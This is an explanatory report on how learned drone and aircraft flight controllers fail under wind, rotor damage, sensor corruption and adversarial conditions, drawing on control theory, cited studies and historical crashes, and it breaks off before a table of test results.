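# How learned flight controllers fail under adversarial and unfamiliar conditions, and how to test for the point of failure

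## Learned flight agents and the meaning of gradual and abrupt failure

A learned flight agent is a program that has been trained to turn sensor readings into flight commands, instead of following rules an engineer wrote by hand. Researchers have built such agents to race small drones, keep delivery drones apart in busy airspace, hold a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) on course in turbulence, and fight simulated air battles. Many of them fly well in the conditions they were trained in, but perform worse when the wind rises, a rotor weakens, a position signal is wrong, or an opponent does something new. How quickly performance falls matters to anyone deciding where and when the aircraft may fly. A gradual decline leaves a chance to slow down or land, but if the decline is abrupt, a long record of good flights is a poor guide to how the next one will go.

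Neural networks, the layered mathematical functions inside nearly all of these agents, have a fairly long history in aviation. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, trace it to the 1990s and describe a NASA and Boeing programme that ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15. In later flights, a network adjusted the controls in the air, and testers compared the aircraft's handling with and without it. The network improved pitch control under structural damage. Under control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slightly better pitch response to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections feed the motion. Those networks kept learning in flight, whereas current agents mostly learn beforehand, in simulation, and fly with fixed parameters.

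### From sensor readings to motor commands

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a quadrotor controller small enough to serve as a worked example. At each step, its network receives observations consisting of the drone's position relative to a target, its orientation, velocity and rate of turn, and the commands from the previous step. The network has 2,084 adjustable parameters and converts these observations into four numbers, one command for each motor.

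Training has to find values for such parameters. The usual method is reinforcement learning: a simulated aircraft flies, a formula scores every step, and an algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever commands earned a higher total. The score is the reward. Eschmann and colleagues used

reward per step = 1.5 − distance from target − 0.2 × orientation error − change in motor commands − 100 if the flight has to end

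where the 1.5 is a bonus for staying aloft. A training flight ends early when the drone strays more than 20 arm lengths from its target, moves faster than 2 m/s or spins faster than 35 radians per second. No term in the formula concerns wind, damage or a bad sensor. Any tolerance of those has to come from the conditions in the simulator, here random pushes and a population of 1,000 different simulated quadrotors. The team trained one larger "teacher" network for each of the 1,000, and then trained the small network to imitate them all.

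The last step is to transfer the agent to a real aircraft. The small network flew ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with no further training. Some bobbed slowly up and down, and the team reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Every simulator leaves something out, and an agent that fits one simulator too closely may depend on details that the real aircraft lacks.

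Domain randomization is the standard remedy. Developers vary the simulator at random between training flights so that the agent doesn't come to depend on one version of it. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) gives ranges for a very small drone: mass within 10% of its measured value, inertia and motor behaviour within 20%, and centre of gravity within a centimetre. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained racing controllers while multiplying the simulator's parameters by random factors between 1 − p and 1 + p, with p at 0, 10, 20 or 30%. On their three-inch drone, the controller trained without randomization passed 46 gates in a twelve-second simulated flight but only 5 to 7 in a real one. With p at 10%, the controller passed 38 or 39 real gates. At 30% it passed 37, and its average real speed was about 6.4 m/s instead of 7.1. Each figure comes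 from only three flights, but the drop at 0% is so large that the small sample matters little.

### Stability, guidance and tactics

Flight control works in layers, and a learned agent can operate at any of them. An inner-loop controller keeps the aircraft stable by correcting its attitude through the motors or control surfaces, often hundreds of times a second. A guidance agent chooses a speed or a path, and the inner loop follows it. A tactical agent chooses manoeuvres against an opponent who responds.

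*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of guidance. Every second, each simulated delivery drone receives a command to speed up by 2.57 m/s, slow down by the same amount or hold its speed. On a real aircraft, a separate controller would carry out the command. Because the simulation treats each drone as a point that can collide but cannot tip over, the results cover collisions but not stability.

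*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) simulates missile combat beyond visual range, with a learned agent choosing the tactics. Every 0.4 seconds the agent picks a change of heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire, while a conventional controller for each aircraft type moves the control surfaces and throttle. An agent trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four other aircraft, after Sun and Tan adapted the low-level controller to each. A win rate does not directly measure how well an aircraft flies, because it depends on the opponent as much as on the agent, and an aircraft may fly perfectly and still lose. The same caution applies to real F-16s flown by AI.

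These labels describe jobs, and one network can do several. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) trained drones to race head to head. Each network receives the rival's position and velocity, and earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for finishing a lap first. The drones learned to overtake and block without being rewarded for either. The same network also outputs thrust and turn rates, with only a fast conventional control loop beneath it, so a bad output can lose the race or crash the drone.

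The division matters because a failure in one layer can look like a failure in another. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) flew a 50-gram quadrotor through gates in wind from electric fans, using a learned guidance policy that outputs desired velocities. Over 80 experiments, the success rate averaged 94.6% when the inner loop corrected for disturbances using measured accelerations, and 36.0% when it was a standard PID controller, which corrects from the tracking error alone. They trained a separate policy with each inner loop, so the comparison does not completely isolate the lower layer's effect. Even so, a tester who saw only the 36.0% might have wrongly blamed the guidance policy.

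### Unfamiliar conditions, adversarial conditions and the degradation curve

An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", condition is one outside the range the agent met in training. For example, Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, evaluated a simulated quadrotor in mean winds of 4 to 12 m/s, then at 13 to 15 m/s as an out-of-distribution test. An adversarial condition is one that an opponent or a test algorithm chooses, within stated limits, to make the agent do badly. The perturbation budget is the largest change it may make. In Zongo and colleagues' work, a false picture of the surrounding traffic replaces the true one with probability R, and no entry in the false picture may differ from the truth by more than a fixed bound. Any claim about the result should include both numbers, because "safe with 35% of readings corrupted" is hard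 to interpret without knowing whether a corrupted position is off by one metre or by sixty.

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of one condition. For pass-or-fail results its height at severity w is

S(w) = flights that succeed at severity w ÷ flights attempted at severity w

The transition point is the severity at which S(w) crosses 50%. The transition width is the range of severities over which S(w) falls from 90% to 10%, so a narrow width means a steep curve.

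The shape of the curve also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Wind force grows roughly with the square of the wind speed relative to the aircraft, so a 12 m/s wind pushes a hovering drone about sixteen times as hard as a 3 m/s wind. Performance that declines steadily with force will therefore decline more and more steeply when plotted against speed. The labelled wind speed can also differ from the wind the aircraft meets. Al Tasim and Sun define wind speed at a height of ten metres, increase it with altitude and cap it at 20 m/s, so at high altitude a flight labelled 15 m/s may face little more wind than one labelled 13 m/s.

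### Abrupt in time, in severity and between versions

Engineers use "abrupt" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A failure can be abrupt within one flight, with control lost in seconds or less. In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) studied 91 real losses of control on four quadrotors, all with conventional controllers. In 83 of them, a violent spin and motor lag set off roll and pitch oscillations that grew until the drone tipped past 90 degrees, which they counted as loss of control. Their warning method tracks how closely successive rotor speed readings resemble one another, and it gave up to 0.9 seconds of notice. On one drone, the alarm came on average before the tilt passed 40 degrees, although the drone routinely tilted beyond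 70 degrees in normal aggressive flying. A loss of control that looks instantaneous from the ground may therefore be preceded by measurable changes that tilt alone would not reveal.

Failure is abrupt across severities when, over many flights, a small increase in wind or damage turns success into failure. *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several controllers on a simulated quadrotor with one weakened rotor, using 100 random courses and thrust losses of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60%. A controller trained only on a healthy aircraft succeeded on 69% of courses at a 30% loss, 11% at 45% and none at 60%. A controller trained with domain randomization over losses of up to 50% succeeded on more than 96% of courses at losses up to 45%, but on only 31% at 60%. Its success rate therefore dropped somewhere between losses of 45 and 60%, near the edge of its training range. No losses in between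 were tested, so it is unknown how much of that interval the drop spans. The success rates also don't show how quickly any single flight went wrong. A third controller, which infers the fault from its recent flight history, still succeeded on more than 70% of courses at a 60% loss, so the physics of the damaged aircraft did not force the other two controllers' collapse at that level.

Failure can also arrive abruptly with a software update. A developer retrains an agent to cure a weakness, the overall score improves, and the new version fails a manoeuvre that the old one flew without difficulty. *Positive-Congruent Training* treats the equivalent in image recognition, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such a case a negative flip and defines

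negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

Suppose the old agent passes 90 of 100 test manoeuvres and the new one passes 94. The new agent may have fixed nine of the ten old failures and introduced five new ones. In that case, its success rate is four points higher, but its negative flip rate is 5%, and a pilot who relied on one of those five manoeuvres is worse off.

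Most evidence on negative flips comes from classifiers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them to be common in language-processing models after even the slightest changes to training, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can also lose robustness to attack on some inputs. For robots, *Teach and Grow* (2026) explains that repairing one local failure changes parameters shared by all the other behaviour, so the developer has to recheck everything.

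There is less direct evidence from flight. Van Beers and colleagues warn that retuning a conventional controller after a loss of control can introduce new weaknesses or leave others hidden. The racing controllers of Ferede and colleagues offer a partial example with learned networks. Their three-inch networks with 0% and 10% randomization had the same architecture and nearly the same average reward in simulation, 78.6 and 77.6. The large difference in gates passed appeared only on the real drone, where the 0% network failed. Replacing the 10% network with the 0% one for its slightly higher simulation score would therefore have introduced a failure that the simulation did not reveal.

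### What averaging and pass marks do to the curve

The success rate across a set of flights can fall gradually even when each flight fails abruptly. In a hypothetical set of ten test flights, each in steadily rising wind, one crashes at 10 m/s, another at 11 m/s, and so on up to 19 m/s. Each flies faultlessly until the wind reaches its limit. The success rate falls by ten percentage points for every extra metre per second, from 100% at 9 m/s to 0% at 19 m/s. The transition point is 14 m/s, where the success rate is 50%, and the transition width is 8 m/s, from 90% success at 10 m/s to 10% at 18 m/s.

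The arithmetic is general. If W is the wind speed at which a given flight fails, the average curve is

S(w) = the probability that W is greater than w

and its slope reflects only how widely the limits differ from flight to flight. Battery charge, payload or the timing of a gust could all spread them out. The average is still the right figure for an operator who wants to know how many of a hundred deliveries to expect back in a 14 m/s wind. It is the wrong one for a safety pilot who wants to know how much warning a single flight will give. The same line could come from ten flights whose tracking worsened little by little until each missed its course. To separate the two cases an evaluator has to record each flight's own limit and how the aircraft behaved just below it.

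Training runs can split in a similar way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that among language models differing only in their random starting point, some succeeded at an addition task and others failed. As model size grew, the average over runs changed fairly smoothly while the most common result jumped. A team that trains only one flight agent therefore risks reporting a jump that is specific to that run.

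Pass-or-fail scoring can also distort in the opposite direction, making gradual failure look abrupt. Suppose a drone's tracking error grows by 10 centimetres for every extra metre per second of wind, from 1.0 metre at 10 m/s to 1.9 metres at 19 m/s, and a flight passes if the error stays below 1.45 metres. The drone passes at 14 m/s with an error of 1.4 metres and fails at 15 m/s with an error of 1.5 metres. Its score drops from 100% to zero between those two speeds, although its error grows by the same 10 centimetres as it does for every other 1 m/s increase.

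*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the mechanism formally: the pass rate is the probability that a continuous score lies beyond a threshold, and it can change sharply while the score changes smoothly. Real errors also scatter. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

transition width ≈ 2.56 × σ ÷ (rise in error per m/s of wind)

With a scatter of 5 centimetres, the width in this example is about 1.3 m/s, and with 20 centimetres it is about 5.1 m/s. Average tracking is the same in both cases, so a tester could produce a steeper curve by running the flights in steadier air.

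Language model researchers have argued over this effect for several years. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that sudden new abilities in larger models might be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, because the underlying measures improve smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) checked two continuous measures on multiple-choice tests and still found a tipping point. Changing the measure therefore tests whether a jump is real, and some jumps still appear after the change.

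In flight, a gradual rise in tracking error can also end in a sudden crash, because the threshold for failure is sometimes a solid object. The race gates used by Ferede and colleagues are 1.5 metres across, so a small drone whose path is 60 centimetres off centre gets through, while one that is 80 centimetres off hits the frame.

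## Why a flight controller can fail suddenly

A flight controller can lose control of an aircraft suddenly, even in open air. The motors and control surfaces have limited force and speed, and every correction takes effect after a short delay. These limits hardly matter in easy conditions, so a controller can fly well until shortly before it loses control.

### When the controls reach their limit

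One equation is enough to show how this happens:

x′ = a·x − sat(k·x) + d

Here x is the aircraft's deviation from its intended state, such as an error in pitch angle, and x′ is the rate at which the deviation changes. The term a·x represents instability, which makes a deviation grow unless something opposes it. The controller opposes it with a push of k·x, and d is a steady disturbance such as wind. The function sat caps the push at the most that the actuator (the motor or control surface) can deliver. An actuator at its cap is saturated, so a larger deviation no longer produces a stronger correction. The numbers below use a = 2, k = 12 and a cap of 10, with time in seconds.

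Below the cap, the deviation settles at x = d/10, where the terms cancel. Once the actuator saturates, the push stays at 10, so x′ = 2x − 10 + d, and the deviation shrinks only if x is below (10 − d)/2. That value is the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the controller can still return the aircraft to normal flight.

| Disturbance d | Steady error | Edge of recovery region | Margin between them | Control used |
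|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 8.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 100% |

The steady error grows by 0.1 for each extra unit of disturbance, so a plot of error against wind is a straight line right up to the loss of control. The edge moves inwards by 0.5 per unit, so the margin between them shrinks by 0.6, six times as fast as the error grows. The error reaches the edge at d = 8.33. Steady flight is impossible in any stronger disturbance, and the deviation grows without limit.

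Gusts cause loss of control sooner. Suppose a gust adds 0.3 to the deviation. At d = 5, the deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the controller removes nine-tenths of the increase within a quarter of a second. At d = 8, the same gust raises the deviation from 0.8 to 1.1, past the edge at 1.0. The actuator is then at full strength, but the aircraft is still moving the wrong way. The distance beyond the edge doubles every 0.35 seconds, growing from 0.1 to about 5.5 in two seconds.

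A gust half that size leaves the aircraft just inside the edge, but the actuator stays saturated for 0.6 seconds before the deviation starts to shrink quickly. Van Beers and colleagues look for this kind of slow recovery in rotor speeds as a warning sign. The size of gust the aircraft can survive also depends on the gust's direction. The recovery region in the model is always 10 units wide, but the wind shifts it to one side and pushes the aircraft towards the near edge. At d = 8, the aircraft could recover from a gust of almost 10 units against the wind, but not from one of 0.3 units with it.

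Control use is therefore an earlier warning than error. In this simple model, it is just the error multiplied by a constant, but it has a known maximum. A tester can see that a surface at 96% of its travel is near its limit, but can't judge an error of 0.8 without knowing the error at which the controller fails. Many controllers also have an integral term, which keeps adding control input for as long as any error remains. In these controllers, the steady error is zero in every wind that the surfaces can counter, so only control use shows the load.

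An automatic controller can hide an aircraft's deterioration from its pilots. *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a US National Research Council study of harmful interactions between pilots and aircraft, gives the example of an ATR 72 airliner that crashed near Roselawn in October 1994. Severe icing had probably degraded its roll control while the autopilot masked the change. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots never regained stable flight.

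The sudden failure in the model comes from combining instability with limited control. Stein (2003) states the general rule in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture from 1989: a controller with limited force or speed can stabilise an unstable system only from nearby states. If a is −2 instead of 2, the aircraft tends to right itself. The actuator saturates at d = 11.7, and beyond that the steady error grows about seven times as fast (0.5 per unit of disturbance instead of 0.07), but the aircraft doesn't diverge. Designers still make some aircraft unstable on purpose because, as Stein explains, making them stable adds weight and reduces efficiency and manoeuvrability.

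Doubling k to 24 cuts the tracking error at d = 8 from 0.80 to 0.36 but leaves the edge at 1.0, because the edge depends only on the disturbance, the instability and the cap. Doubling the cap to 20 instead leaves the error at 0.8 but moves the edge out to 6.0. The second change adds far more protection, but a comparison based on tracking error would favour the first.

### Corrections that arrive late

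A higher gain (the k in the model) also has a price once corrections arrive late. If the controller acts on the deviation as it was a moment ago, small deviations die out only while the delay stays below

longest tolerable delay = arccos(a ÷ k) ÷ √(k² − a²)

The longest delay the controller can tolerate is 0.119 seconds with k = 12 and 0.062 seconds with k = 24. With a longer delay, the deviation swings from side to side by growing amounts, even in still air. The controller with k = 24 tracked more closely, but it tolerates only about half the delay. The slow bobbing of some of Eschmann and colleagues' real drones was a mild case of the same effect.

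Engineers usually express delay as phase lag, the part of a cycle by which the correction trails the motion:

phase lag in degrees = 360 × delay ÷ duration of one cycle

When a correction lags a swing by 180 degrees, it arrives after the swing has reversed and makes it bigger. The phase margin is the extra lag a control loop can absorb before its oscillations no longer die out. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives a typical phase margin of 45 degrees for the Swedish Gripen fighter.

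A very unstable aircraft may not be able to reach the required phase margin. Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions its pitch deviations could double in about 0.12 seconds. The hardware could follow commands accurately only up to about 40 radians per second, mainly because the fuselage bent and the computers sampled at a finite rate. Under Bode's integral, feedback cannot suppress disturbances at some frequencies without amplifying them at others, and the total penalty is greater for an unstable aircraft. Stein used this law to show that the best possible design had a phase margin of about 35 degrees, short of the 45 that the military standard required. Several design teams had already failed to find an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew under a special exemption.

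Bode's integral applies strictly only to linear controllers, and a neural network is nonlinear. But a smooth network behaves almost linearly close to steady flight, so training is unlikely to get around the limit. Stein's rule of thumb is that the usable bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate at which deviations grow, but for the X-29 it was less than seven times that rate.

### Surfaces that cannot move fast enough

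A rate limit, which caps how fast a control surface can move, can turn good handling into violent oscillation because the lag it adds depends on the size of the command, unlike a plain delay. The National Research Council describes what happens when a surface follows a regular back-and-forth command. When the command is small, the surface follows with a slight lag. When the command is larger, the surface reaches its top speed for part of each cycle, but its position still follows closely. When the command is only a little larger again, the surface moves at top speed for most of the cycle, its motion becomes a triangular wave, and it falls far behind.

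The extra lag may then push the control loop past its phase margin. The resulting oscillation makes the controller issue even larger commands, which add more lag. Stein shows the same pattern in a simulated X-29 with rate limits. The aircraft responded normally to small commands, oscillated at somewhat larger ones, and diverged after a very small further increase.

According to the National Research Council, most severe oscillations captured in flight recordings involved rate limiting, and in most cases the pilots reported a sudden onset. The recordings do not always show whether the oscillation or the rate limiting came first. Engineers have often blamed ordinary lag for starting the oscillation, and held that the system reached its rate limit only once the swings were large. The Council considered rate limits a possible but neglected trigger, and cited analyses in which exceeding the limit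 made the loop unstable immediately. In the Council's worked example, this happened only when the loop was already running at very high gain, with a phase margin below 20 degrees. Such conditions are rare, which helps explain why tests can miss them.

An F-14 came close to disaster for this reason during flight tests. The team wanted to know whether it could refuel in the air on a backup control module, which cut the top speed of its horizontal tail from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They knew the risk, so they approached the tanker in stages, and the handling stayed excellent to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, the aircraft began to pitch violently. By the time its probe came free, it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees.

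Recordings from a later, similar event showed that the pilot's stick inputs tripled in the seconds before contact, as the task changed from holding formation within feet to steering a probe within inches. The team had used distance to increase the difficulty step by step, but the important variable was the size of the control inputs, which barely changed until the last few feet.

The YF-22, a prototype fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base on 25 April 1992 after its controls became more sensitive without warning. The pilot had made a low pass over the runway and raised the landing gear to climb away. Raising the gear while the steerable engine nozzles were on put the flight computer into a setting meant for high altitude, which converted stick movements into much larger pitch commands. Test procedures required the nozzle steering to be off near the ground, but the team had left it on.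 The aircraft began pitching up and down at about 40 feet and hit the runway after four or five oscillations. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was a total loss.

The flight recording shows the effect of the rate limit. The aircraft oscillated at 0.67 cycles per second, and its horizontal tail could move at up to 60 degrees per second. The tail could therefore travel at most 22 degrees from its central position in a quarter of a cycle (0.37 seconds), and the recorded swings reached about 20 degrees. Investigators found no malfunction, and later piloted simulations did not reproduce the event.

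A change in sensitivity can start an oscillation even without a rate limit. Many flight computers amplify large stick movements more than small ones, to give fine control near the centre. In the National Research Council's example, the computer amplifies movement beyond a certain stick position three times as much as movement up to it, and the pilot is already working so hard that a 50% increase in overall gain would start a lasting oscillation. Moving the stick one-third further than that position is enough to cause this increase. If movement up to the position produces a response of 1, the extra third adds another 1, so a movement of 1.33 produces a response of 2, which is 1.5 times the normal response.

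The Gripen, an unstable aircraft, crashed twice under similar circumstances. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype swung from side to side while landing and tumbled along the ground. Stein, writing before the official findings came out, cited press reports that the control hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the surfaces hit their rate limits. *The Gripen*, an account by the Aeroseum museum, says that the pilot and the flight control system had ended up working against each other.

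The evidence is better for the second crash, which happened during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The pilot rolled sharply to level the wings, which drove the control surfaces to their deflection limit and shortly afterwards to their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than expected, and the pilot reversed the stick, demanding still more from surfaces already at their limits. The effective delay between stick and pitch response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. For someone correcting a swing that takes 1.5 seconds per cycle, the delay grew from less than a fifteenth of a cycle to more than half. The nose pitched up, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds.

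The automatic stabilisation failed at the same time because it worked through the same saturated surfaces. A learned agent that commands a conventional inner loop could cause the same conflict by demanding manoeuvres so large that they use up the surface movement the inner loop needs for stability. However, all these accidents had a human in the loop. A learned agent might learn to avoid the surfaces' rate limits if its training simulator modelled them realistically, but it would have no incentive to if the simulated surfaces moved instantly.

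### The X-15 and a controller that adjusted itself

An early case is the loss in 1967 of one of the three X-15 rocket planes. It carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that continually reset its own gains in flight, since the same surface movement has very different effects in thick air and near the edge of space. The MH-96 measured its own output around 0.5 cycles per second, the frequency at which instability was likely to appear. It raised the gain if the oscillation there was weaker than a set threshold and lowered it if the oscillation was stronger. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry. However, the method also kept the controller permanently close to the point of oscillation.

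On 15 November an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading, passed its peak altitude of 266,000 feet pointing 15 degrees to the right, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The MH-96 then began a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither dies out nor keeps growing, which prevented further recovery. The X-15 broke up at about 65,000 feet and the pilot died.

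Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They had no flight recording of the crash, so they worked from radio transcripts and assumed that the electrical fault had made one pitch-and-roll surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, paused near 15 degrees, then departed from its path near the top of the climb and spun. The adaptive gains also went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the peak or the pilot's recovery from the spin. A single sudden loss of control effectiveness could therefore have produced most of the sequence, but the simulation does not show that the real fault was of this kind or size.

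The team then simulated the same fault with a modern adaptive controller, and the aircraft completed the manoeuvre. One important difference was how the new controller handled saturation. When a surface is at its limit, some error remains however strong the command, and a controller that adapts to this error may keep changing its gains to no effect. The new controller calculated how much of the error came from saturation and adapted only to the rest. Dydek and colleagues concluded that it would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but a simulation of one assumed fault is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

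### What training adds

Saturation, delay and rate limits affect both hand-written and learned controllers. Learned controllers have additional weaknesses because their behaviour depends on the states covered in training.

Training adjusts a network's output only for the kinds of state that occur in training. For other states, the output is whatever the fitted function happens to give. Developers normally clip it to what the actuators can do, which limits its size, but it can still easily be wrong. In the model from the start of this section, suppose a network has learned the push of 12x perfectly for deviations up to 0.6, but its output levels off at 7.2 beyond that, as can happen when a network's internal functions flatten out for large inputs.

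For disturbances up to d = 6, this network and the hand-written controller settle at exactly the same error. But at d = 5, the edge of the network's recovery region is already at 1.1 instead of 2.5. Just above d = 6, the network loses the aircraft while using only 72% of the available control, whereas the hand-written controller keeps it stable until d = 8.33. Control use is a reliable warning of failures caused by the physical limit, but it may not warn of failures caused by the edge of the training data. The weakened-rotor experiments of Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice.

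Both learned and hand-tuned controllers can have high local sensitivity, where a small change in input causes a large change in output. An engineer who sets a gain too high can look it up, but a network's effective gain varies from state to state and nobody sets it directly. With a delay of 0.08 seconds, the model is stable at a gain of 12 and unstable at 24. A network with an effective gain of 12 almost everywhere and 24 in one small region would therefore fly steadily until a change in the wind moved its resting point into that region.

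Li and van Kampen (2025) warn in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* that an overly sensitive neural controller may produce oscillating or saturated commands. They cite earlier simulated and trained controllers for an F-16, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft whose commands switched rapidly back and forth when the tracking error was near zero.

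A learned controller's own errors can also take the aircraft into unfamiliar states. Its output helps determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake doesn't affect which picture it receives next. A slightly wrong command moves the aircraft to a slightly less familiar state, where the next command may be worse. If the deviation shrinks by 5% at each step, the aircraft recovers, but if it grows by 5%, it doubles about every 14 steps, or every seventh of a second for an agent acting 100 times a second. A small deterioration in the commands can be enough to turn a shrinking deviation into a growing one.

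The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth or shrinkage as the average rate at which two almost identical starting states move apart. If the largest exponent λ is negative, the states converge. If it is positive, a small difference between them grows roughly as e^(λt). Motion that stays within a limited region despite this growth is chaotic.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method, then new for trained agents, to seven simulated benchmark tasks, ranging from moving a point and balancing a pole on a cart to making jointed figures walk and run. They trained agents with three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, repeating each training three times, and compared them with a controller that did nothing, for which the exponent was zero. On the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 made the motion stable, but Dreamer V3 made it mildly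 chaotic. On the four walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion.

In one walking task, changing the figure's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made its motion clearly different after about 50 steps. Total reward could also differ greatly between nearly identical starts, even for an agent that did well on average. Young and Pugeault then added a training penalty for unpredictable motion to Dreamer V3. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks, in one case from 0.169 to 0.065, but it was still positive on six of the seven. When they added sensor noise, the modified agents did better than the originals on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two.

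None of these tasks involves an aircraft, and chaotic motion does not always mean loss of control. A chaotic walker can stumble within safe bounds and still earn a high reward. But if the range of an aircraft's chaotic motion extends past the edge of the recovery region, a starting difference too small to measure could decide whether the aircraft survives. Individual losses would then be hard to predict, but the average curve might also be less steep, because flights at the same wind speed would end differently.

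### Conditions that favour a gradual decline

Spare control authority is the most dependable protection against saturation. In the model, doubling the cap from 10 to 20 raises the largest disturbance the controller can hold from 8.33 to 16.7, while doubling the gain raises it only to 9.17. Stronger motors or faster control surfaces add authority, and an operator can preserve it by carrying less or flying more gently. With authority to spare, errors can grow for some time before the controls reach their limits, which gives a monitor or a safety pilot time to respond.

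Smooth outputs help prevent problems with rate limits and excessive sensitivity. Eschmann and colleagues used a fixed penalty on command changes. Li and van Kampen tie the penalty to the actuator's speed, so that it increases when commands change faster than the limit allows. In simulated flight, their controller oscillated less and tracked better than the version without the penalty, although they assumed noise-free measurements of the aircraft's full state.

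Filtering the controller's output is a simpler way to smooth it, but a filter adds phase lag. Li and van Kampen cite quadrotor work in which filtering an already trained controller could leave lasting oscillations, so they include the filter during training. A controller can also be too smooth, because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum speed of response. Stein expected that redesigning the Gripen's control laws to work within its rate limits would reduce performance somewhat.

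Online adaptation, in which the controller adjusts itself during flight, can turn an abrupt failure into a temporary loss of accuracy. If a rotor weakens and the controller identifies the change, it can compensate as long as the remaining rotors have spare thrust. But adaptation can also cause abrupt failures. Emami and colleagues point out that fast learning tends to produce high gains, which can saturate the actuators and excite vibrations that the designer's model leaves out.

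Learning during flight also takes time. In *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025), a controller learned to follow a changing angle of attack (the angle between a wing or body and the oncoming air) while a simulated vehicle was already flying. For about the first ten seconds, its gains were too low and the tracking error moved away from zero at times. From 15 to 17 seconds, the control surface oscillated rapidly, and the flight became steady only after about 20 seconds. A controller that learns at this pace could keep up with ice that builds over several minutes, but not with an event like the second Gripen accident, which lasted less than six seconds.

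## How learned controllers degrade in unfamiliar conditions

To draw a degradation curve, a team trains a controller on one range of conditions and then tests it in steps inside and beyond that range. Researchers have run such tests, or similar ones, on drones, a small aeroplane and a spacecraft, mostly in simulation. The tests usually had only a few steps, and several stopped before the controller failed. The results therefore give a better idea of how far good performance extends than of how steeply it declines beyond that point.

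### A rotor that loses thrust

The clearest sweep is the weakened-rotor test by Zhou and colleagues. Their simulated quadrotor weighed 330 grams and could produce a total thrust of 3.5 times its weight. Every controller flew the same 100 courses, each with five waypoints, at each of five levels of thrust loss.

The success rate of the controller trained only on a healthy drone fell by 58 percentage points as the loss increased from 30 to 45%. The controller trained with domain randomization had a drop of at least 65 points between losses of 45 and 60%. Randomization delayed the steep drop until the loss was about 15 points greater, but there is no sign that it made the drop more gradual.

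Physics sets an outer limit. To hover level without spinning, each rotor has to carry a quarter of the drone's weight, so the weak rotor's reserve is

greatest thrust of the weak rotor ÷ thrust it needs in a hover = 3.5 × (1 − thrust loss)

The ratio is 2.45 at a 30% loss, 1.93 at 45% and 1.4 at 60%, and it reaches 1 at about 71%. Sharp turns need more thrust than hovering, so the practical limit on these courses is probably lower. The adapting controller's success rate is still above 70% at a 60% loss. If the drone cannot complete a course beyond a 71% loss, that rate has to drop to near zero within about 11 more percentage points of loss. Better training can bring the transition point closer to the physical limit, but that leaves less room for a gradual decline.

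The adapting controller uses two networks. An encoder condenses recent flight samples into six numbers, which the main network receives as extra inputs. Each sample records what the drone observed, what it was commanded to do and what happened next. In training, the team scored the encoder on how well the six numbers helped to predict the drone's next movement and reward, which pushed it to capture the effects of the fault. In flight, both networks stay fixed and only the six numbers change. They start as random values because there is no flight history yet, and the controller improves them as samples accumulate.

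Some of the drones counted as crashed may have stayed stable but turned too wide. In training, the simulator recorded a collision whenever the drone left a fixed box of airspace. If the tests used the same rule, a larger box would have given a different curve.

### Extra weight

Zhou and colleagues also varied the drone's mass while keeping the same motors. Four controllers had each trained at a single mass. Two others had trained on masses from 250 to 500 grams, one with domain randomization alone and one with adaptation. All six flew simulated drones through a sharp switchback turn, and the table gives their times in seconds.

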